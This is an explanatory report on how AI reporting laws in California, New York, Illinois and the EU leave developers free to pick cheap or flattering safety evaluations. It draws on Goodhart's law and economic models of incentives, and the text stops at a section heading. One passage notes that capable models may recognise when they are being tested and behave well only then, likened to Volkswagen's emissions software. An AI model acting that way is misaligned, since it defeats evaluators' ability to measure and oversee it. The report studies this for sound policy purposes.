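# How AI reporting requirements can favour convenient evaluations over informative ones

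## Evaluations, reporting duties and Goodhart's law

AI reporting requirements are legal duties to tell a regulator or the public how an AI system performed in tests, or what risks its developer or user found in it. California, New York City and the European Union all have them, in different forms. They share a problem with school league tables and hospital targets. Readers judge the company by its report, and the company often decides what goes into it, so the company gains by picking tests that cost little or are likely to give good results. Such tests may reveal little about the risk that prompted the law.

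Suppose a developer has to report whether its new model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. It could run the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice set covering biology, chemistry and computer security, and have a score in an afternoon. Or it could put novices in a laboratory, give half of them the model and compare how far each group gets. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind, which involved 153 people and lasted eight weeks. If a law requires an assessment but does not name the test, the developer can comply with either one.

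The choice of evaluation can give readers quite different ideas of how much AI helps novices. In the laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core steps, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer instead, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The tasks differed, so both results can be right. Only nine people completed the core steps in the laboratory trial, so it may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

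### What makes an evaluation informative

An evaluation is any systematic test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, whether a question set or a laboratory trial. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. The WMDP benchmark measures whether a model picks the right answers to questions about hazardous subjects, and whether that amounts to measuring danger is a question of construct validity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment whose biological tests are mostly question sets, lists construct validity among its limitations.

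An evaluation is convenient if the developer chose it because it was cheap, quick or unlikely to embarrass the company. It is publishable if the developer can release the result without revealing hazardous details or trade secrets, and in a form that outsiders can compare with other models' results. It is informative if its possible results would change a well-informed reader's estimate of the risk.

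Informativeness has some simple arithmetic behind it. When a developer reports that a model passed a safety test, the reader's odds that the model is dangerous should change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If 95% of harmless models and 90% of dangerous ones would pass an evaluation, a pass lowers that estimate only to about 9.5%, so the result is of little use. If instead only 20% of dangerous models would pass, a pass lowers it to about 2%. The published result is a pass in both cases.

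Being publishable does not make a test more likely to have the useful ratio, and some of the features that make WMDP easy to publish make it less likely to. Its questions are public, so they can turn up in a model's training data. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such contamination can inflate apparent capability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, a higher score makes the model look worse, so this error does not flatter the developer. WMDP's fixed answers allow automatic scoring, but a real attacker does not get four options to choose from. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) acknowledges that multiple-choice formats represent real threats poorly, and that it relied on benchmark scores as a stand-in because it lacked comprehensive studies of how much the models help people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used WMDP's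 408 chemistry questions and similarly cautions that differences in score do not directly establish differences in the ability to assist an attack.

WMDP is still a useful benchmark. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material relevant to biological threats out of models' training data and needed a standardised measure of the factual knowledge that remained, which WMDP's biology questions provided. A low score can also be useful in a risk report, since a model that cannot answer written questions about virology is unlikely to coach a novice through weeks of laboratory work. High scores are harder to use, because once a model knows the written answers, a few more points do little to show whether it could help an amateur recover from a failed cell culture.

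A low score ordinarily suggests that a model lacks the knowledge being tested, but if the model has been trained to score low, it may only mean that the training worked on those questions. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Researchers use WMDP to evaluate methods of removing hazardous knowledge from models, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that a reduced score after such treatment does not demonstrate that the capability has gone.

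### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had previously had the steadiest relationship with national income. Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. Britain had changed its system in 1971, and Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of his original paper.

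At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant this more or less as a joke and based it on limited observation, with no deeper theory. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was following an earlier reformulation by Keith Hoskin.

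*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that the psychologist Donald Campbell had a parallel law, which arguably came first. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In a school experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a later case in England's hospitals. Under waiting-time targets for emergency departments in the 2000s, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, and some made patients wait outside in ambulances. Official figures showed 90% of patients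 seen within four hours, but a survey of patients put the figure at 69%.

Goodhart observes that once authorities have set a target, they want to show that they met it, and may hesitate to act when they suspect the people they regulate of manipulating the outcome. A regulator that has campaigned for reporting duties could have a similar reason to accept a report that contains little information as compliant.

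### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure used to represent it to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms and acknowledge that these go beyond what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without bad faith. If a measure is the goal plus random error, selecting for a high measure also selects for luck. When the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, luck accounts, on average, for half of an unusually high score's distance from the mean. A developer that runs several equally good safety tests and reports the best result will therefore tend to overstate its model's safety, even if it believes the figure.

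Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A question set that once separated harmless models from worrying ones may no longer indicate how dangerous a model is when every new model outscores the experts.

In causal Goodhart, somebody intervenes on the measure, or on something connected to it, and breaks the link that made the measure a useful sign. Suppose a regulator notices that careful developers write long safety reports and makes long reports compulsory. Developers will then write longer reports without taking more care.

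Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. A developer that knows the regulator will look at one published score can pick the test on which its model looks safest. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law in this category, along with the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. In that story, the regulator's own incentive created the problem. A reporting duty can do the same, because a developer that never cared about its score on a biology benchmark starts to care when it has to publish one.

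The AI case is harder than that of hospitals or central banks because, where an AI law leaves the test open, the company under scrutiny also chooses the measure. Hospitals had to find ways around a waiting-time target that the government had set.

How much damage follows depends on how large the errors can get. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, the goal plus a discrepancy, and work out what happens to the goal as someone selects for ever higher values of $M$. If $G$ and $\xi$ are both normally distributed with mean zero, with variances $a$ and $b$ (where $a > b$) and covariance $c$, then for large $m$

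$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] \sim \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The goal keeps rising with the threshold $m$, even though the correlation between goal and measure among the selected cases shrinks to zero. They call this outcome benign. In their other example, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, and large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal is low. Selecting for a high measure then drives the goal towards its minimum, which they call the strong form of the law.

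Letting developers choose their own safety tests looks more like the heavy-tailed example. There is no obvious limit on how far a test's results can differ from the actual risk, and the tests that most understate the risk are the most tempting to choose. This is only an analogy, since Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversaries out of their model, but adding an adversary seems unlikely to reduce the problem.

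### Exploiting a test, training for it and choosing it

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and co-authors apply Goodhart's law to AI oversight. They argue that the same industry competition shapes both AI models and the benchmarks and other evaluations used to measure them, so a model's measured behaviour can diverge from its behaviour in use. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and altered the car's performance until the test was over.

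Discussions of this kind often conflate three behaviours that need different remedies. First, a model can exploit a test. Gasser and co-authors cite evidence that the most capable models can recognise when they are being evaluated, and such a model might behave well during the test even if nobody designed it to. Second, a developer can train for a test, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had inadvertently been included in GPT-4's training data. Third, a developer can choose which test to run and which result to report. This doesn't require the model to exploit the test or the developer to change its training, and every published number can still be accurate.

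Reporting duties most directly affect which tests and results developers choose, because the law requires a report but leaves the developer to fill it in. The developer may also choose the pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces passages from the safety framework of xAI, the company behind the Grok models. In them, xAI lists WMDP and two other benchmarks as measures of biological risk, and sets a release criterion that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on a separate, internal benchmark.

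Outsiders have trouble detecting a skewed choice of evaluations. They can rerun a public benchmark, but they cannot see a test that the developer considered and dropped. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of even independent assessments. Public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics themselves.

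A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, normally stay fixed during a test. Gasser and co-authors therefore overstate one point when they describe AI models as absorbing the lessons of an evaluation while it is still under way, without human involvement. A score affects the next model because people decide to train towards it, and the law can regulate those decisions.

They propose that oversight bodies keep reviewing whether their measures still track the risk, and that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone revalidates it. They also recommend several separate measures instead of a single combined score. Thomas and Uminsky give similar advice, partly because several metrics are harder to game at once. Using several measures works if someone other than the developer sets the list, or if the developer has to publish every result on it. Otherwise, a longer list of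 tests gives the developer more to pick from.

### From the legal text to the published report

The choices come in a rough order. The legislature writes the duty, leaving some matters to the developer. The developer then picks a test, such as the WMDP questions or the laboratory trial, and separately decides whether to run it. A developer that expects an awkward result may prefer not to have one. If the chosen test could never have produced a worrying result, careful work later in the process cannot make it informative.

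If the test goes ahead, the testers have to turn the model's output into a score, and small technical decisions can change that score. During the tests for the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, two models sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so the testers used another language model to extract the intended answers. Without that step, the scorer would presumably have marked those answers wrong, and the models would have looked less knowledgeable and therefore safer. A developer with several scores then decides which to publish. For a new model, the published report is usually a system card, the developer's own account of its tests, risks and safeguards.

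## What the laws require and what they leave to the developer

The frontier-AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require the largest developers to assess whether their models could cause large-scale harm and to report what they find. They let developers choose how to make that assessment, and none requires a specific test. The laws differ mainly in how much of the method the developer has to show and in who, if anyone, checks it.

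### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the testing duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a covered company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains such a model must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar details, but does not have to publish test results.

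A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and review it every year. Whenever it deploys a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one, it must also publish a transparency report. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

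The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

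For biological weapons, the legal question is roughly how much a model adds to what is already public. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits that question well because its control group could use the internet. A WMDP score involves no such comparison, but a developer may still choose it.

The developer makes this choice when it writes and applies its framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of third parties to assess risk, and the adoption of national and international standards. The developer sets the thresholds itself. Since the duty is to describe an approach, a developer that seldom uses outside evaluators could presumably comply by saying so.

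In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative sections set no standard for the summaries. They do not require a developer to report how many attempts the model had at each task, which tools it could use or how much effort went into elicitation. One company could give its WMDP score in a sentence while another described a laboratory trial over ten pages, and both would have provided a summary. The statute encourages but does not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years.

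Once a large developer publishes a framework, the state can fine the developer for not following it. This gives the framework's promises some force, but it also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A company that commits to a laboratory trial for every new model violates its framework if it skips one, while a company that promises only suitable biological evaluations could probably comply by running WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark.

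The framework also affects what the company has to report. The required summaries cover assessments conducted "pursuant to" the framework, so a developer that voluntarily runs an extra test and dislikes the result may not have to mention it. The main constraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a report that emphasises a reassuring score and omits an alarming one. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely trusted its benchmark, and could show that competitors used the same one, would probably have a decent defence.

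The statute does not require anyone outside the company to check any of this before publication. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The statute does not expressly empower the state to rerun an evaluation or demand the data behind one. It protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and such reports may be the most likely way for a withheld result to come out.

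Developers also use their models internally, sometimes long before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, which removes one reason for picking a bland test, the fear of public embarrassment. But the duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that has made no assessment appears to have nothing to send.

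*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The report says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and it treats the level of detail in frameworks as something the state still has to decide. So far, the statute relies much more on companies' own risk management and disclosure than on government verification.

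### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European rules are more demanding about method. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. That is a tenth of California's figure, and the Act sets no revenue threshold. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but Article 55 does not list the protocols. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

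The Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers that Article 55 covers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that does not sign it has to show compliance in some other way.

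Signatories agree to carry out evaluations that are at least state of the art. The chapter's examples of methods include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people, so both WMDP and the laboratory trial would qualify as methods, and the developer again picks. But the chapter also sets conditions on how the developer carries out its evaluations, which SB 53 does not:

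- **Rigour.** Results should be free of flaws in the set-up, should carry over to conditions outside the test, and should be reproducible.
- **Elicitation.** Testers should try hard enough to limit the risk of underestimating the model, and should match what a realistic attacker could get out of it.
- **Resources.** Evaluators need relevant expertise and enough time, computing power and access to the model.

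A developer that relied on WMDP alone would have trouble meeting the first condition, because it would have to argue to the Commission's AI Office that multiple-choice answers indicate what happens in a laboratory. The office receives a report on each model, but the public may see only a summary, so the office can know much more about the method than outside researchers do.

The code also requires independent external evaluations. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on the code, describes two exemptions. A developer does not need external evaluators if it cannot appoint a qualified one, or if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that has already been through the process. Similarity depends partly on benchmark performance, so benchmarks that are easy to run can help exempt a developer from external evaluation.

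These obligations began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. From 2 August 2026, it can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Of these powers, access to models probably matters most for the choice of test, because it would let the AI Office repeat a developer's evaluation or try a different one.

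### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

Other American states have mostly followed California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, with laws in New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's SB 53, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*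 (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The new text, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), matches SB 53 almost word for word in places.

Illinois followed in July 2026. The main differences among the three states, drawn from the statutes and from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
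|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Results of risk assessments | Published summary | Published summary | Published summary in machine-readable form |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
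| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Main state body | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

The words "in detail" may make it slightly easier for New York to challenge a vague framework. The amended act also gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which it might be able to use to specify what a summary must contain.

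The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the audit report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

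But auditors check compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and reports, and those rules let the developer choose the test. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the biology benchmark it promised in its framework and reported the score correctly, without having to ask whether the benchmark was a good choice. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may not help them much in judging that choice. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in an accounting trade publication, argues that the law calls for a profession that does not exist.

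The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and its own arrangement with AI companies is voluntary. In September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed a set of commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors.

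### Changing the framework after publication

Since the state laws and the EU code all rely on frameworks that developers write, a developer can also change what it has promised to test. If it makes a material change, the three states require it to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code must send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Neither the state laws nor the code requires a list of every commitment that changed.

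In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader misses as a result. Zhu collected 43 versions of safety frameworks from the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul, and any explanations they published for their revisions. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

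For each material change, Zhu asked whether somebody who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced ($A$). If the account mentioned the commitment or its general class but gave no direction or substance, it was partially announced ($P$). Otherwise it was silent ($S$). Counting the changes of each type gives two rates:

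$$\text{strict}=\frac{S+P}{A+P+S}\qquad\qquad \text{lenient}=\frac{S}{A+P+S}$$

Eight of the revisions came with an account from the developer. They contained 392 material changes, of which 134 were partially announced and 118 unannounced, giving a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%. The headline finding, that readers cannot identify about two-thirds of material changes from the developer's account, depends on counting a vague announcement as no announcement. That seems fair for someone checking a particular promise, but less so for someone who only wants to know which parts of a framework to reread. Grouping the changes by section of the document lowers the strict rate to 49%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them, and Zhu excludes them from both rates.

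Some of the changes directly affect testing. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research and development compared with 2020–2024 rates. The new version refers only to historical rates, although the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". A test result can much more easily contradict a claim that a model falls short of doubling the pace of research than a claim that the acceleration is not "substantial". OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but its next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

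Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu does not infer intent from this. The people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about new policies. "Silent" in the study also refers to what an outside reader could see.

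A language model did the first pass of coding and other model runs checked it, but no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The strict rate is less reliable than the lenient rate because it depends on the boundary between announced and partially announced changes, where the coders disagreed most. On a sample coded by two further models, their codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, while Zhu's gave 58%.

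California's duty to justify changes has not visibly helped so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. These are too few revisions to determine the law's effect, but an improvement would have been somewhat surprising, because a developer can satisfy the duty by giving general reasons for a revision.

### The case for leaving the choice open

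Legislatures have good reasons not to specify which tests developers must run. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and acting late leaves society exposed. They also point out that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

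Critics of the earlier state bills warned that a computing threshold fixed in law can become obsolete, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates. A benchmark would probably become obsolete sooner. If California had written WMDP into the statute, every large developer would have had a reason to train for it, and replacing it would have taken another bill. A company that passed the official test would also have had less reason to pay for a laboratory trial.

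Governments sometimes prescribe the metric, as New York City does for hiring software and California does for self-driving cars. But those rules cover fairly specific products, and nobody has a comparably settled way to measure whether a general-purpose model could help someone kill large numbers of people.

These points support leaving the choice of test to people who can revise it quickly, but they do much less to justify short summaries. A law can require a developer to describe the tests it ran, the effort it put into elicitation and the results it left out without prescribing a particular benchmark, and the EU code already requires much of this. A stronger objection to detailed reports is that they could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. This applies mainly to published reports, and California already has a confidential channel for assessments of internal use.

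## Why a developer may choose a weak test or no test

Economists studied similar choices long before AI reporting requirements existed. Research on employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure, helps explain why a developer might neglect an informative evaluation in favour of one that is easier to report. Research on sellers who could find out whether a product is dangerous, but might then have to tell buyers, helps explain why a developer might prefer not to find out whether its model is dangerous.

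### Dividing effort between two tests

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs with several parts. At the time, people were debating whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking and pupils' speaking and writing, which the tests did not cover, and preferred a fixed salary to a bonus for part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right, even if teachers respond strongly to pay and the tests measure basic skills well. A bonus increases effort but also shifts it between duties, and the harm from that shift can outweigh the benefit of the extra effort.

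A developer's evaluation team faces a similar problem. Suppose it puts effort $e_1$ into a test that is easy to report, such as the WMDP questions, and effort $e_2$ into an informative one, such as a laboratory trial with novices. As an illustration, with invented numbers, let the cost of this effort be

$$C=\tfrac12\left(e_1^2+e_2^2\right)+0.5\,e_1e_2$$

The squared terms make each additional unit of work on a test cost more than the last. The final term makes work on one test raise the cost of additional work on the other, as would happen if both tests needed the same few biologists.

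Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be what the developer gains from a unit of effort on each test, whether that gain is legal compliance, good publicity or useful knowledge. The developer adds effort to each test until the gain from one more unit equals its cost:

$$w_1=e_1+0.5\,e_2,\qquad w_2=e_2+0.5\,e_1$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$e_1=\tfrac43\left(w_1-0.5\,w_2\right),\qquad e_2=\tfrac43\left(w_2-0.5\,w_1\right)$$

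If both rewards are 10, each test gets 6.67 units of effort. If a reporting law then raises the reward for the easily reported test to 14, effort on that test rises to 12 and effort on the informative one falls to 4. The informative test is as valuable to the developer as before, but the biologists now have less time for it.

Total effort rises from 13.3 to 16, so a regulator who counted hours of safety testing would see a 20% improvement. But suppose a unit of effort on the informative test yields four times as much information about the risk. Total information, $e_1+4e_2$, then falls from 33.3 to 28. It keeps falling until the reward for the easily reported test reaches 20, when the developer abandons the informative test and total information is 20. Raising the reward further increases information again, because the developer has no more effort to take away from the informative test, but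 the reward would have to reach 33.3 to restore the original amount.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied the more general case in which a worker's pay depends on a measure other than the employer's real objective. Such contracts usually fail to produce the best behaviour, even if the worker does not mind risk, and their success depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Roughly, a distorted measure rewards the wrong mix of work, while a risky one varies for reasons outside the worker's control.

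A WMDP score carries little risk in this sense, since a second run should give nearly the same number, but it could be a badly distorted measure of danger. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured something closer to what legislators worry about, but its small numbers made the result depend more on chance. A regulator that insists on precise, comparable figures will tend to reduce risk and may increase distortion.

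### When rewarding the easy test does no harm

The fall in information depends on how strongly the two tests compete. Write $k$ for the 0.5 in the cost formula, and $v$ for the number of times more informative the second test is. As long as the developer runs both tests, each extra point of reward for the easily reported one changes total information by

$$\frac{1-kv}{1-k^2}$$

This is negative only if $kv$ is greater than 1. With $v=4$, the law reduces information if $k$ is above 0.25. At $k=0.2$, effort on the informative test still falls, from 8.3 to 7.5, but the extra work on the other test more than makes up for it, so information rises from 41.7 to 42.5.

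A developer with a slack budget has a $k$ of about zero, because its staff can take on one test without neglecting the other. Effort on the informative test stays at 10 after the law, and information rises from 50 to 54. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that people will do some work without a bonus and, up to that amount, will divide their time as the employer asks.

Work on one test can also help with the other, which makes $k$ negative. Staff who learn to draw out a model's full ability on written biology questions may be better prepared to run a laboratory trial, and may learn from the questions which topics to include. At $k=-0.5$, the law increases effort on both tests, and information rises from 100 to 116.

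Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus when an employer can measure only one of two tasks:

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits to the employer of a little more work on each task, $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measure. The $C$ terms describe how costs rise with effort, and $C_{12}$ corresponds to $k$. With the numbers from the first illustration, the numerator is $1-4\times0.5=-1$, so the best bonus is negative. In practice, that would mean fining a company for running WMDP, which is unlikely to happen. The formula gives the same sign when $\sigma^2$ is zero, so making the easily reported test more accurate would not solve the problem.

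Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that contracts for home remodelling seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. In their model, a contractor who gets such a bonus puts everything into speed and nothing into care or courtesy, which the homeowner cannot measure. Contracts for commercial buildings often include such bonuses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to more standardised work that lets the buyer specify and monitor quality. A reporting duty should similarly do less damage where a regulator can check how well the developer carried out its tests.

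Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and another worker the rest. A developer could have one team run the standard benchmarks and another, with its own budget, run the laboratory trial. This would not help much if managers could move the trial's money to the benchmark team before a reporting deadline.

Spending an afternoon on a single benchmark such as WMDP would probably not keep staff from running a laboratory trial. The multitask model fits better where a law rewards a long list of standard tests and extensive documentation, which could occupy the experts needed for such a trial for months.

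### Why silence ought to look suspicious

The multitask model assumes that the developer benefits from learning what the informative test would show. But if the result might be embarrassing, the developer could prefer to withhold it or not run the test. According to a well-known argument in economics, withholding the result should not work.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or give a vague description but cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is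 empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Grossman assumes the seller has a monopoly and no repeat customers, to make the temptation to hide bad quality as strong as possible.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst, so the salesman discloses everything. If readers of system cards behaved like this buyer, a developer would gain nothing by hiding the results of a laboratory trial, and the law would only need to forbid lying.

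But a reader of a system card usually does not know which tests the developer has run. If the card does not mention a laboratory trial, the developer may have disliked the result or may never have run one. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe firms with bad news as riding "on the coattails" of firms that know nothing. Buyers trust silent firms somewhat less than average, but they cannot assume the worst of all of them. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same effect for a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive, since buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one.

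Some readers may not think about missing tests. In the model in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014), a firm becomes less likely to disclose a product's adverse effects as the share of buyers unaware of them grows. Many people who read about a new AI model have presumably never heard of a laboratory trial with novices, so they would not notice that a system card lacked one.

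### How compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

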